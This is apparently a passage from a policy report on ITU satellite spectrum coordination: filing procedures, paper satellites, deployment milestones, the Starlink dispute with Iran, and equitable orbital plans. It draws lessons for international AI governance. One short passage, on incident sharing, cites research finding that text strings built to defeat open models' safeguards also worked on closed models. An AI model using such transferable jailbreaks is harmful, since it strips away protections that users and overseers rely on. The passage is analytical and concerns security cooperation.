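1. **Advance publication.** The ITU publishes a general description of the planned network, so that other governments can see what is coming. For networks that need coordination, it now takes this description from the coordination request.
2. **Request for coordination.** The government sends detailed technical data. ITU staff check that the plan fits the Radio Regulations and identify the governments whose networks it might disturb.
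3. **Negotiation.** Other governments have four months to object and must give technical reasons. The newcomer has to seek agreement with those who filed earlier, for example by lowering its power or narrowing its beam. Earlier filers must also try to make room.
4. **Bringing into use.** A satellite that can use the frequencies must stay at the position for 90 days in a row, within the seven years.
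5. **Entry in the Master Register.** The government sends the final details, which it may do up to three years before use begins. Staff check them against the Regulations and the results of the negotiation. If some earlier filer still objects, the ITU can sometimes record the network under special conditions.

Optus signed a contract for its satellite in June 2020 and expected delivery in May 2023. It had chosen a new, unproven design, and parts arrived late. The satellite is now unlikely to reach its orbital position before 2029, so Australia asked for two more years. The Radio Regulations Board, a panel of twelve elected experts that rules on such requests, refused in July 2026. According to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), the Board found that Optus had knowingly accepted the risk. Australia will lose its claim to the satellite's frequency bands unless it finds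 another satellite to use them.

Governments must also keep their entries accurate after launch. *Critical registrations along the satellite lifecycle* (Glaude, Marchetti and O'Donnell, 2025) explains that a government must update or withdraw an entry when a mission ends, unless a replacement satellite takes over immediately. At its July meeting, the Board ordered staff to delete a Chinese network, BLMIT-1, from the Master Register because China had not answered a request and two reminders to show that a satellite was still using it.

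### Why operators comply without penalties

The ITU cannot fine anyone. It relies mostly on the fact that interference usually spoils both signals. Suppose satellites A and B send on the same frequency to the same area, and a dish that points at one picks up the other at a hundredth of full strength. Ignoring other noise, the ratio of wanted to unwanted signal is

for A's customers: 100 × (A's power ÷ B's power)

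for B's customers: 100 × (B's power ÷ A's power)

With equal power, both ratios are 100. If A quadruples its power, its own ratio rises to 400 and B's falls to 25. If B then does the same, both ratios return to 100, but both operators are using four times as much power. The two ratios always multiply to 10,000, so neither operator can gain by raising its power except at the other's expense. Moving the satellites further apart or using different frequencies helps both.

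Under first come, first served, the later filer has to adjust. An operator that doesn't file avoids some paperwork, but its expensive satellite then has no recognised protection from other operators' interference. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, treat the ITU as an example of governing shared resources under "mutual vulnerability", a condition in which they argue even self-interested rivals will accept technical standards.

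Compliance is much worse where the harm is one-sided. Italian FM radio stations have interfered with stations in neighbouring countries for about 20 years, and Croatia alone has sent about 11,700 reports. The ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record that Italy produced a serious plan only after the European Commission opened a legal procedure that could end in heavy fines. But by July, Italy had suspended its FM talks with France because of the procedure, and the Board complained of a glaring lack of progress.

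Self-interest also fails to prevent interference when a state wants to cause it. Russia complained to the Board in 2026 that someone in Ukraine was deliberately jamming its Yamal 402 satellite, which carries television channels. The Board urged Ukraine to obey the rules, but two countries at war have little reason to protect each other's broadcasts.

### Paper satellites

A filing secures a place in the queue before anyone has built anything, so the place is valuable. In the late 1980s the Pacific kingdom of Tonga claimed 16 geostationary positions, far more than it could use. After protests from other countries and the satellite organisation Intelsat, it kept six. *One million (paper) satellites*, by Falle, Wright and colleagues, reports that a company called Tongasat filed for the kingdom and leased positions to foreign satellite companies.

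Others followed Tonga's example. In September 2000 the head of the ITU's radio bureau told the Board that the coordination system was on the "verge of collapse", according to Via Satellite (2001). Almost every geostationary position had up to a dozen filings. Governments had agreed in 1997 that filers in some bands must name the manufacturer and launch company, and the ITU had begun charging for its work. The radio bureau's present director credits the charges with ending that wave of paper satellites. Falle and colleagues say more cautiously that the charges partly curbed it.

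Large constellations in low orbit brought a second wave of filings. In September 2021 Rwanda filed for Cinnamon-937, a constellation of 337,320 satellites. The press linked it to E-Space, a company in France founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. Rwanda cannot launch satellites itself, and as of early 2026 nobody had launched one for Cinnamon-937.

Falle and colleagues searched the ITU's database of filings as received for every constellation of at least ten satellites filed from 2017 to 2022, and tried to remove repeated filings for the same satellites. They found more than 300 constellations with over one million proposed satellites in total, more than 115 times the number of satellites then operating. One constellation, Cinnamon-937, accounted for up to a third of the proposed satellites. Eight constellations had more than 10,000 satellites each.

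The total is uncertain because companies file in ways that make duplicates hard to spot. SpaceX filed through the United States, Norway and Germany, and split one generation of Starlink across about 22 filings. The ITU limits how much a low-orbit constellation may interfere with geostationary satellites, and splitting can also let a constellation that would exceed the limit as a whole pass in pieces. The ITU advises against this but had not banned it when Falle and colleagues wrote.

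China made its largest filings in the last days of 2025, for about 203,000 satellites. Hill, in *Weekly Wrap*, reports that two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for 96,714 satellites each, and that China submitted them one day before the institute behind them was officially registered. Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* gives a higher total. At the rate at which the whole world launched satellites in 2025, 203,000 would take

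203,000 ÷ 4,434 ≈ 46 years

American companies have ambitions on the same scale. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Paper calls for satellite ceiling linked to brightness* (2026), SpaceX has proposed roughly a million satellites to the US regulator. Companies are also filing through Tonga again, as SpaceX did in 2023 for 29,998 satellites.

Later applicants have to coordinate with the holders of these claims even if nothing has been launched. Some filers may be sincere but short of money, and others may hope to attract investors or sell their place in the queue. The ITU cannot easily tell them apart when they file.

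### The 2019 milestones

Until 2019 an operator could hold frequencies for an entire constellation by launching a small fraction of its satellites. That year the ITU's members agreed on deployment milestones for constellations in the main commercial bands. An operator must have 10 percent of its satellites in orbit after two years, 50 percent after five and all of them after seven.

Those years start only when the original seven-year period ends. The timetable for CTC-1, which China filed on 29 December 2025, would be as follows.

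| Deadline | Years after filing | Satellites required |
|---|---|---|
| December 2032 | 7 | 1 |
| December 2034 | 9 | About 9,670 |
| December 2037 | 12 | About 48,360 |
| December 2039 | 14 | 96,714 |

China could therefore hold a claim to the full constellation for nine years with a single satellite in orbit, and to part of it for 14 years. To keep the full claim after 2034, it would need slightly more satellites than Starlink had in early 2026.

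An operator that misses a milestone loses only part of its claim. If it misses the 10 percent mark, it keeps a claim to ten times the number of satellites it has launched, and if it misses the 50 percent mark, it keeps twice the number it has launched. Suppose a company can realistically launch 1,000 satellites but files for 10,000. After nine years it has 100 in orbit, and the ITU cuts its claim to 1,000. It ends up with the same claim as an honest filer, and it has paid only the filing fee to hold places for 9,000 extra satellites for nine years.

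Falle and colleagues doubt that the milestones deter speculation, because governments filed for more than 900,000 satellites after adopting them. Those filings suggest that the distant deadlines deterred few applicants, but they don't show whether the milestones will eventually remove false claims, because a constellation filed in 2020 does not face its 10 percent deadline until 2029.

The Board has already had to consider how to apply the milestones to an older network, Liechtenstein's 3ECOM-1. The network had to deploy 50 percent of its satellites by June 2026, but the rocket its operator was counting on failed in January. The Board had excused the network from the 10 percent milestone in 2023. This time it asked for proof that the satellites would have been ready. In November, Space Intel Report wrote that regulators had given Open Cosmos, apparently the network's operator, more time but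 halved its constellation. Early signs suggest that the Board takes the milestones seriously, at least with small operators.

### The backlog and the quarrel over fees

In 2021 the ITU said it was processing filings in two months or less (de Selding, *ITU says satellite fillings now processed in 2 months or less*). By March 2026 a request for coordination took 14 months, although the rules allow only four. The two figures may not measure quite the same work, but processing has clearly slowed. In October Space Intel Report put the queue at more than 4,000 filings.

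Part of the difficulty is the size of the constellations, each of which staff have to check against power limits. A workshop presentation by the ITU (2023) mentions systems of more than 485,000 satellites with up to five alternative layouts. A hiring freeze made the backlog worse. Yvon Henri, a member of the Board, warned in March that long delays could lead governments and operators to disregard the rules altogether. The ITU's Council has since given the space department more resources for two years, and officials expect new staff to need nine to twelve months to clear the backlog.

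The backlog also delays the fee income that could help reduce it. Under the ITU's accounting rules, a fee counts as income only once staff have published the filing. At the end of 2025, the ITU had received 4.2 million Swiss francs in fees that it could not yet spend and had not invoiced another 3.8 million.

Governments disagree about who should pay for processing satellite filings. The ITU's *Satellite Network Filings* (2026), a proposal by its secretariat, puts the cost at 15.75 million francs and reports that fees have fallen short of costs since 2021. Every member state gets one free filing a year and may choose which, so large countries can choose their most expensive. Some developing countries share the benefit of theirs with multinational companies. The secretariat suggests making each country's cheapest filing the free one, which would have brought in about 989,000 francs more in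 2024, or reserving free filings for poorer and disadvantaged countries. Some delegations want the ITU's general budget to cover free filings instead. The secretariat hopes to introduce a new system in 2028.

None of this would discourage a rich filer. The ITU's fees are meant only to recover its costs and take no account of what the spectrum is worth, and its members have rejected fees designed to deter excessive filing. If the ITU charged its entire 15.75 million francs to China's latest filings, the bill would be

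15,750,000 ÷ 203,000 ≈ 78 francs per satellite

The radio bureau's director told the Board that wealthy companies can easily afford the current payments. Hill suggests fees based on market value. Falle and colleagues suggest higher fees for large filings, or a deposit that operators get back when they remove their satellites from orbit. A deposit per satellite seems better, because it would tie up a lot of a speculator's money but cost an honest operator little in the end.

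### Starlink in Iran

Iran complained to the Board in March 2023 that Starlink was providing internet service on its territory without the licence that the Radio Regulations require. Under a 2019 resolution, the government responsible for a satellite network must also, "to the extent practicable", limit ground stations to countries that have authorised them. Norway had filed for the satellites, and the United States was associated with the filing.

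Norway and the United States replied that Starlink did not sell its terminals in Iran and that checking the location of every terminal was not feasible. According to the ITU's record of the case, *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, people had smuggled the terminals in and registered them at foreign addresses. Starlink switched off those Iran identified, but others kept working.

The Board did not accept the claim of impracticability. Users in Iran had received a warning message in English and Persian, so Starlink evidently knew where they were. Starlink had also disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area. From October 2023 the Board repeatedly asked Norway and the United States, in sharper language each year, to have the terminals in Iran disabled.

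Neither government complied. Norway would not compel the operator without an explicit rule, and the United States argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate. The advocacy group ASL19 (2026) reports that in January 2026, during protests in Iran, the Iranian ambassador wrote to the ITU that "terrorist groups" were using Starlink to coordinate sabotage. In March the Board formally found that Norway had broken the rules, but said it had no authority to suspend the network's frequencies. Iran asked for a suspension again, and the Board gave the same answer in July, at the eleventh meeting to discuss the case. Norway and the United States had not replied.

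The case fits the explanation of why operators usually comply. Iran complained about permission, and the Board noted that the complaint did not concern harmful interference, so Norway and the United States would have gained nothing from obeying. The Board can delete a network that no longer seems to exist, but it cannot act against a working one whose government ignores the Board in a case like this.

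Stronger powers would have had a drawback, because switching off the terminals would have helped the Iranian government control communication during protests. An AI body with enforcement powers would face similar requests from governments that want to censor. Tech Policy Press' *Global fight over who governs communications satellites heats up* reports that Iran, later joined by Russia, put unauthorised satellite services on the agenda of a world radio conference. The next conference, in 2027, will take up the subject.

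### Where AI users could harm one another

Chips are scarce, like spectrum, but developers compete for them only when they buy them. One country's training run does not interfere with another's, so an entry in an international register of training runs would not protect a developer from anything. The register's designers would have to attach some other benefit, such as permission to buy export-controlled chips.

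Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate, as some already do with electricity. American data-centre companies often ask several utilities to connect a project they will build only once. One utility, AEP Ohio, had requests for more than 30 gigawatts. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved terms that make large new data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to twelve years, even if they use less. Requests to AEP Ohio soon fell to about 13 gigawatts. This supports the case for deposits on satellite filings, and for charging anyone who reserves a share of compute under an AI agreement.

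AI agents on the web are closer to radio users. A website that cannot tell a customer's shopping agent from an attacker's may block both, which hurts the site and the honest agent's operator. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in 2024. The following year the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a group to work on a way for automated visitors to identify themselves to websites. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025.

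An unsigned agent would be much like an unrecorded satellite, since nobody would have to accommodate it. But the incentive to sign weakens when a website's owner wants to keep even honest agents out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising a shopping agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's permissions. Signatures would also do little to stop agents with stolen credentials, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

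Self-interest gives developers less reason to share alerts about incidents. A warning from one company can protect others because their models have weaknesses in common. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of open models often worked on ChatGPT and other closed models too. But the company that sends a warning gains little directly, and may embarrass itself or help a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Such a group could copy the ITU, which protects only those who take part, by sending alerts only to companies that contribute their own. That might work between competitors in one country. Rival governments would be more reluctant, because a flaw in a model is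 also a way to attack whoever uses it.

Military systems are one case where the harm would plainly be mutual. If two navies' uncrewed ships collided, both would lose equipment, and neither could be sure the other had not ordered an attack. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement under which American and Soviet warships signalled their intentions and kept their distance. It would not slow a race in AI, because each side could still build what it liked, but both navies would have a reason to comply even without inspectors.

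## Securing access for countries that arrive late

A first-come, first-served rule suits countries that can already pay for a satellite. In the 1960s and 1970s most countries could not, and many of their governments feared that the good orbital positions and frequencies would be gone by the time they could. They were latecomers, states that gain the ability to use a technology after others have taken the best positions. Their attempts to protect themselves had very uneven results.

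### Sharing as a principle

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and requires states to carry them out for the benefit of all countries, whatever their level of development. It also leaves every state free to explore and use space. The freedom has mattered far more than the duty. A state with a rocket can exercise the freedom at once, but the duty specifies no amount, deadline or recipient, so nobody can show that a state has broken it.

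Developing countries tried to fill this gap through COPUOS from the late 1980s, and some wanted firm obligations to share technology. The General Assembly adopted a declaration on the subject in December 1996. Under it, states with space programmes should pay particular attention to developing countries, but all states remain "free to determine all aspects of their participation" in cooperation. A space power can therefore choose whom to help, with what, and for how long.

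Voluntary help has still been useful. Kenya's first satellite reached orbit from the International Space Station in 2018, under a programme that UNOOSA and Japan's space agency had started three years earlier. But the satellite was a cube about ten centimetres across, and Japan can end the programme at any time.

### Claiming the orbit and the Moon

In December 1976 eight equatorial countries, including Colombia, Indonesia, Kenya and Uganda, issued the Bogotá Declaration. Each claimed the segment of the geostationary orbit above its territory and said that anyone who wanted to keep a satellite there would need its permission. The signatories argued that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity and was therefore a natural resource rather than part of outer space. They also pointed out that the Outer Space Treaty does not define where space begins.

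The equatorial countries that claimed the geostationary orbit above their territory were right that outer space had no agreed legal definition, but their argument from gravity was weak. The mass of the whole Earth holds a satellite in place, not the land beneath it, and the same gravity holds satellites in every other orbit. Other poor countries also had little to gain from the claim. Land covers only about a fifth of the equator, so a few countries would have controlled orbital positions that all others needed permission to use.

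Other states rejected the declaration and went on placing satellites without asking the signatories, who could not remove them. The signatories may have gained something in negotiations, because the ITU constitution now requires members to take account of developing countries' needs and "the geographical situation of particular countries". That wording does not give equatorial countries orbital positions of their own, and Colombia was still asserting its claim in 2024.

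The Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon's natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". Its parties promise to set up an international regime when mining is about to become feasible. The regime must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon.

The United States helped negotiate the Moon Agreement but never signed it. The L5 Society, an American group that promoted settlements in space, lobbied the Senate against it. Opponents argued that no company would invest in a mine if an international body could set the terms later. The Soviet Union did not join either, nor has China. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed laws that let companies own what they extract, and the American-led Artemis Accords also treat extraction as lawful.

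Accepting the common heritage principle in 1979 would not have cost the space powers any current income, because nobody was mining the Moon. The same was true of the 1967 ban on claiming territory, which they did accept. But the ban protected each superpower from the other, whereas common heritage would have required them to share future gains with countries that could offer little in return.

### A reserved position for every country

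The ITU went further than any of the space treaties by giving each country a specific orbital position and specific frequencies. A 1977 conference adopted a plan for television satellites serving Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific. According to the Space Studies Institute, the United States preferred to wait for better technology, and the conference postponed a plan for the Americas, which followed in 1983. In 1979 another conference called for a meeting that would, in the ITU's words, "guarantee in practice for all countries equitable access" to the geostationary orbit. That led to a second plan in 1988, for satellites carrying telephone calls and data.

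The 1988 plan gives each country an allotment of one orbital position, 800 megahertz of spectrum in each direction and coverage of its own territory. A country can hold this allotment without owning a satellite. To use it, the government converts it into an assignment, a claim that includes the technical details of a real network. If the government then misses the eight-year deadline for using the frequencies, it gets its original allotment back, according to ITU's *The Fixed-Satellite Service Plan (Appendix 30B)* (2020).

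Jian Wang, who headed the ITU unit in charge of the plans, argues that sharing the orbit first come, first served is efficient because it follows actual demand, while planning secures equitable access by reserving capacity for future use. Wang adds in *BSS & FSS Plans (Appendices 30/30A & 30B)* that the ITU protects a reserved position from harmful interference even when nobody is using it, but for many countries that protection failed.

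### How Uganda's position decayed

In 2022 the ITU's members asked for a yearly report on the condition of the plans. The ITU (2023) gave its Council figures for every country's reserved television channels, using a measure called the equivalent protection margin. If one ignores interference from neighbouring channels, the margin is

margin = signal-to-interference ratio − 21

with everything in decibels. Decibels are a logarithmic scale, on which a value of d stands for a ratio of 10^(d/10). The 21 decibels are the level of protection the plan aims for, so at a margin of zero the wanted signal is 10^2.1, or about 126, times as strong as all the interference put together. A negative margin means less protection than the plan intended.

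The ITU calculates the margin at several points in each country. The table gives the value at the worst point, for signals from the satellite to the ground.

| Country | Position | Margin in 2000 | Margin in May 2023 | Fall in the ratio of signal to interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 17° east | 3.6 dB | −22.26 dB | 385-fold |
| Greece | 1.2° west | −0.43 dB | −23.12 dB | 186-fold |
| Namibia | 18.8° west | 8.64 dB | 4.20 dB | 2.8-fold |
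| Germany | 18.8° west | −0.18 dB | −0.64 dB | 1.1-fold |

Uganda's margin fell by 25.86 decibels, a factor of about 385. In 2000 a Ugandan satellite's signal would have been about 290 times as strong as the interference. By 2023 the interference would have been a third stronger than the signal, and viewers could not have received the channels. Germany's signal-to-interference ratio fell by only about a tenth. These figures are calculated from the networks in the ITU's records because Uganda has no television satellite to measure.

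The ITU's rules let a newcomer do a little damage without asking. According to ITU's *Characteristics and effectiveness of frequency sharing criteria for the broadcasting-satellite service* (2021), a newcomer may push a positive margin down to −0.45 decibels, or lower a negative one by another 0.45. After the first newcomer had used up Uganda's positive margin, the rest of the fall would have taken

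(22.26 − 0.45) ÷ 0.45 ≈ 48

more newcomers, each using the full tolerance. The ITU's list held only 115 additional networks under this plan for Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific, spread all around the orbit. Most of the damage therefore probably came from networks that needed Uganda's agreement.

They could get agreement through silence, because the rules treat a government that does not answer a reminder from the ITU within 30 days as having agreed. The ITU attributes the general decline mainly to growing use of this "implicit agreement". The notices appear in a technical circular that comes out every two weeks, and a ministry with a few engineers may easily miss one about a satellite it does not yet have.

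The decay is also self-reinforcing. Under the rules described by the ITU, a similar newcomer must stay about 8 degrees away from a reserved position with a margin of zero. If the margin is −20 decibels, the newcomer can come within 2.4 degrees, because a little more interference hardly changes a total that is already so high.

Poverty is only part of the explanation. Namibia shares Germany's position in the orbit and kept a healthy margin, while Greece's margin at its worst point was lower than Uganda's. Uganda's position is in a stretch of the orbit that European television companies use heavily. But at their best points, Greece's margin was −0.69 decibels and Uganda's was −21.55. The countries that gained were also mostly rich. Luxembourg, home of the satellite company SES, had 14 of the 115 additional networks, and no country in sub-Saharan Africa had any.

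### The repair

In 2019 the ITU's members adopted Resolution 559, which let countries with badly degraded television channels apply for new orbital positions. Fifty-five countries were eligible and 45 applied. By April 2023 the ITU had entered 41 of the new assignments in its list, after two years of negotiation with the governments whose networks might suffer interference.

ITU's *Reports called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) records that the World Radiocommunication Conference of late 2023 granted all 41 requests, giving 40 countries replacement positions and South Sudan its first. Afghanistan, Equatorial Guinea, Malta and Seychelles hope to get theirs at the next conference, in 2027. According to an ITU circular, the 2023 conference "overwhelmingly" endorsed the special measures that had helped the requests succeed.

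The new positions are much better than the old ones but often fall short of the original standard. Uganda moved to 26.6 degrees west, where its worst margin was −4.65 decibels when it applied. This means its ratio of signal to interference is about a third of what the plan aims for, though about 58 times better than before. A dish in Kampala would also have to point about 23 degrees above the horizon instead of 72, so hills and buildings could more easily block the signal, which would also pass through more rain. Of the 45 positions requested, 32 had a negative margin at their worst point.

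The 2023 conference also changed the rule that had caused most of the problems. A newcomer that would exceed the tolerance now needs the affected government's explicit agreement. The tolerance remains, so margins can still shrink, but much more slowly.

The 1988 plan has held up better, with a few bad exceptions. In 2023, interference with Malawi's allotment in one band was eight times as strong as the signal. Two countries have since restored their allotments under a new procedure. The ITU (2024) reported that nine countries that had joined it after 1988, most of them in the Balkans, received their first allotments. Seven members still have none, including Eritrea, Latvia and Timor-Leste.

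### The ten countries that used theirs

Foggia and Mendas, two engineers at the satellite company Eutelsat, write in *Effective space plans for satellite connectivity and broadcasting* that "many countries" have converted their 1988 allotments into assignments. The ITU's tables for May 2023 show ten, none of them African: Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States. A converted allotment may not have a satellite in service, so fewer than ten countries could be using theirs.

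A reserved position saves a country from queuing, but a geostationary satellite and its launch usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which a satellite serving one small country rarely earns back. Via Satellite reported in 2009 that critics called the plans inefficient for this reason, and that ad hoc changes to make them practical tended to block the countries the plans were meant to help. The 1988 plan also relies on dated technical assumptions, such as ground dishes 2.7 or 5.5 metres across, far larger than the ones most customers now want.

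African governments made more progress by pooling their efforts. By 2023, their joint organisation, RASCOM, had four networks, filed through Côte d'Ivoire, in the 1988 plan's list. It has had a satellite in orbit since 2010.

### Intelsat

Intelsat was a much larger version of the same idea. Eleven countries, led by the United States, founded it in 1964 to own and run a single worldwide system of communications satellites. Its members were governments, which usually appointed their national telephone company to invest and vote.

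Each member's share of the investment followed its share of the traffic. A member that used the system more paid more of the cost, received more of the earnings and had more votes on the board. The smallest share was 0.05 percent. At the start the American company Comsat held 61 percent and managed the system. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes, and major decisions needed at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or nearly all the governors. It would have taken

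40 ÷ 0.05 = 800

of the smallest members to match one at the limit. Small countries could still gain a voice on the board, because groups of them from the same region could share a governor however little they had invested. There was also an assembly in which each country had one vote, but it had little control over the business.

Poor countries accepted this inequality because they got a service. Intelsat charged the same for a given type of circuit on every route, so revenue from busy links across the Atlantic helped pay for quiet ones to Africa and the Pacific. Its coverage became worldwide in July 1969, just in time to broadcast the Moon landing. A country still had to build a ground station, but it did not need its own satellite. By 2001 Intelsat had more than 140 members. The Soviet Union had stayed out and set up a rival, Intersputnik.

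The American government also used its launch monopoly to protect Intelsat. In the early 1970s France and West Germany asked NASA to launch their Symphonie communications satellites. Washington agreed only on condition that the satellites not compete commercially with Intelsat. The French used this to argue for an independent European rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979. By the mid-1980s it was winning many of the world's commercial launches.

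Competition eventually made the arrangement unworkable. Private satellite companies entered the market in the 1980s, and undersea optical cables took over the busiest routes, whose earnings had supported the others. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law to push Intelsat to privatize, and Intelsat's members turned it into a private company in July 2001. A small intergovernmental body still oversees the company's duty to serve countries that depend on it. Investment firms bought Intelsat in 2005, it went through bankruptcy from 2020 to 2022, and SES acquired it in 2025.

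Joint ownership nevertheless gave latecomers far more than the principles or the reserved positions did. It worked partly because the rich members needed the poor ones. An American company could not sell calls to Kenya unless Kenya built a ground station and connected it to its telephone network.

### Who has the compute

AI developers need foreign partners much less. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied several hundred large AI computing clusters and found that the United States had about 75 percent of their total performance and China 15 percent. The sample covered only part of the world's AI compute, but researchers at Oxford University found a similar concentration that year. Only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and hardly any were in Africa or South America.

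Many of the same countries are missing from negotiations on AI governance. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven international governance initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the OECD. Seven rich countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries took part in none.

Governments have already agreed on principles. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity, both without a vote. Like the 1996 declaration on space, both resolutions let donors decide how much help to give.

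A latecomer could instead claim an input that AI developers need. The claim gives it leverage only if it can withhold that input, which the Bogotá signatories could not do. Indonesia, one of those signatories, had more success with nickel. It banned exports of the raw ore in 2020, and foreign companies built smelters there. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have similar leverage over AI because they supply chips or the machines and materials to make them, but few poor countries have such leverage.

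Some proposals would have developers commit, before any gains exist, to sharing them. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a "windfall clause", under which companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. The idea has the same difficulty as the Moon Agreement, because the companies most likely to make such profits would give up the most by signing. OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. When it removed the cap in October 2025, the non-profit instead received an ordinary stake of about 26 percent.

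### Shared compute and joint laboratories

A fund for computing would resemble the ITU's reserved positions, with some money attached. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global fund of three billion dollars to build AI capacity in developing countries. If the fund spent everything on renting chips at two dollars an hour, it could pay for

3,000,000,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 171,000 chips

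for one year. That is about twice the capacity Epoch AI estimated for Huawei's Horinger site, but the money would then be gone, and the fund is also meant to pay for training and data.

A fixed stock of chips would lose its value much faster than a position in orbit. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, roughly the rate of the past decade. A stock that never grew would shrink 385-fold relative to those runs in

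log 385 ÷ log 4 ≈ 4.3 years

Uganda's position took 23 years to lose as much. Defining a share as a percentage of each year's new chips would avoid this loss, but the buyers first in line would have to agree to give way. The fund's designers should also require a country's explicit consent to any change that reduces its share, so that it cannot lose chips because a small ministry failed to answer a letter.

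Unlike an orbital position, compute is useful in small amounts. A university can rent a few chips for a week to adapt an open-weight model to a local language. Even a small share of compute may therefore be worth having, as long as it comes with staff who know how to use it.

Joint laboratories are the AI counterpart of Intelsat. The 2023 paper that proposed a Commission on Frontier AI also suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced models and spread access to them. In 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AI that matches human abilities. They liked that the United States had kept a leading position in Intelsat while giving others a stake and a vote.

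Such a laboratory would appeal to allies that can contribute money or parts of the chip supply. Countries with neither would have much less to bargain with than Kenya had in the 1960s. The laboratory would also face rivals from the start, whereas Intelsat had about two decades before private competition arrived. If members could buy a better model elsewhere, they would have little reason to keep paying.

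### Chips in return for safeguards

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes making access conditional on compliance. An international agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance, and promote research and access. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that fell short could regain access by improving its rules.

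The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. Belfield thinks chips suit similar restrictions because few companies make them. Each controlled item in the nuclear trade has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Chips are also hard to stockpile because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. A supplier's threat to stop selling therefore stays effective as long as its chips remain the best.

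This gives a latecomer something the ITU plans never did, a route to the equipment itself. But the agreement would not pay for the chips, so it would help a rich country like Saudi Arabia more than a poor one like Uganda. Belfield also acknowledges that countries may resent it, as many resent the NPT, for allowing only some countries to have a dangerous capability. The nuclear powers promised disarmament talks and peaceful technology in exchange, and many other states think they have not kept those promises. An AI agreement would be easier to defend if the supplier countries submitted their own developers to the same inspections.

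Symphonie suggests that countries may look for alternatives if the conditions for access seem self-serving. France and West Germany accepted the American terms once, then helped build a rocket that freed them from those terms. China is already developing its own chips to replace American ones. In 2024, Belfield expected a Chinese supply to be years or even decades away, but DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's chips were handling substantial traffic for one of its models. Chinese suppliers' output is still small, but if they begin to export in quantity, a country that finds the agency's standards too strict could buy from them instead.

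### Access without spreading the danger

Wider access can also spread dangerous abilities. This was less of a concern for most of the space precedents. Using an Intelsat circuit did not teach a Kenyan telephone company how to build missiles, because the countries that owned the satellites kept control of them while everyone else received the service. How far AI institutions can copy this arrangement depends on what latecomers receive.

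| What the latecomer receives | What else it needs | Can others watch for misuse? | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | An internet connection | Yes, from the requests | Yes |
| Time on shared chips | A model and skilled staff | Partly, through the operator | Yes |
| Its own chips | A model, staff, electricity and a building | Only with inspections or devices on the chips | No, but it can stop selling more |
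| A model's weights | Chips and staff | No | No |

The first row is closest to Intelsat. Governments could agree that developers would offer all countries the same model at the same price, with the same safeguards, and could use the earnings from rich customers to subsidise poor ones. This would do very little to spread the ability to build frontier AI. Some risk of misuse would remain because criminals everywhere would have access, though they can already open accounts in most countries.

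A supplier takes less risk when it can withdraw a service, but its customers' access is less secure. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, customers had no say. A hospital system in Kampala that relied on such a model would want more protection than a contract with an American company. Intelsat's members had votes, and its treaty obliged it to serve them all without discrimination. An AI agreement could offer similar protection by listing the only grounds for cutting a country off and requiring notice, so that the country had time to switch to another supplier.

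Open-weight models offer the opposite trade-off, because nobody can take them away once a country has downloaded them. They have probably done more for latecomers than any international proposal so far. But they also give the same abilities to anyone who wants to remove the safeguards, and the countries that use them have no say in what the next model will be able to do or whether its developer will publish its weights.

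## Choosing a forum and a rule for decisions

Latecomers can ask for better terms only in a forum that admits them, and what they get depends on how that forum makes decisions. COPUOS now has 110 members, and any one of them can block a decision, a power that dates from a Soviet boycott.

### How COPUOS stopped voting

When the General Assembly set up a temporary committee on space in December 1958, the Soviet Union wanted as many seats for its allies as for America's. It did not get them, so it stayed away, as did Poland and Czechoslovakia. India and Egypt stayed away too, to avoid appearing to take sides. The other 13 members wrote a report on space law without the Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite.

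The permanent committee of 1959 had 24 members, seven of them from the socialist bloc, according to the Space Studies Institute. A Western majority could outvote the bloc, and the two sides could not agree on how the committee should work. It did not meet until November 1961.

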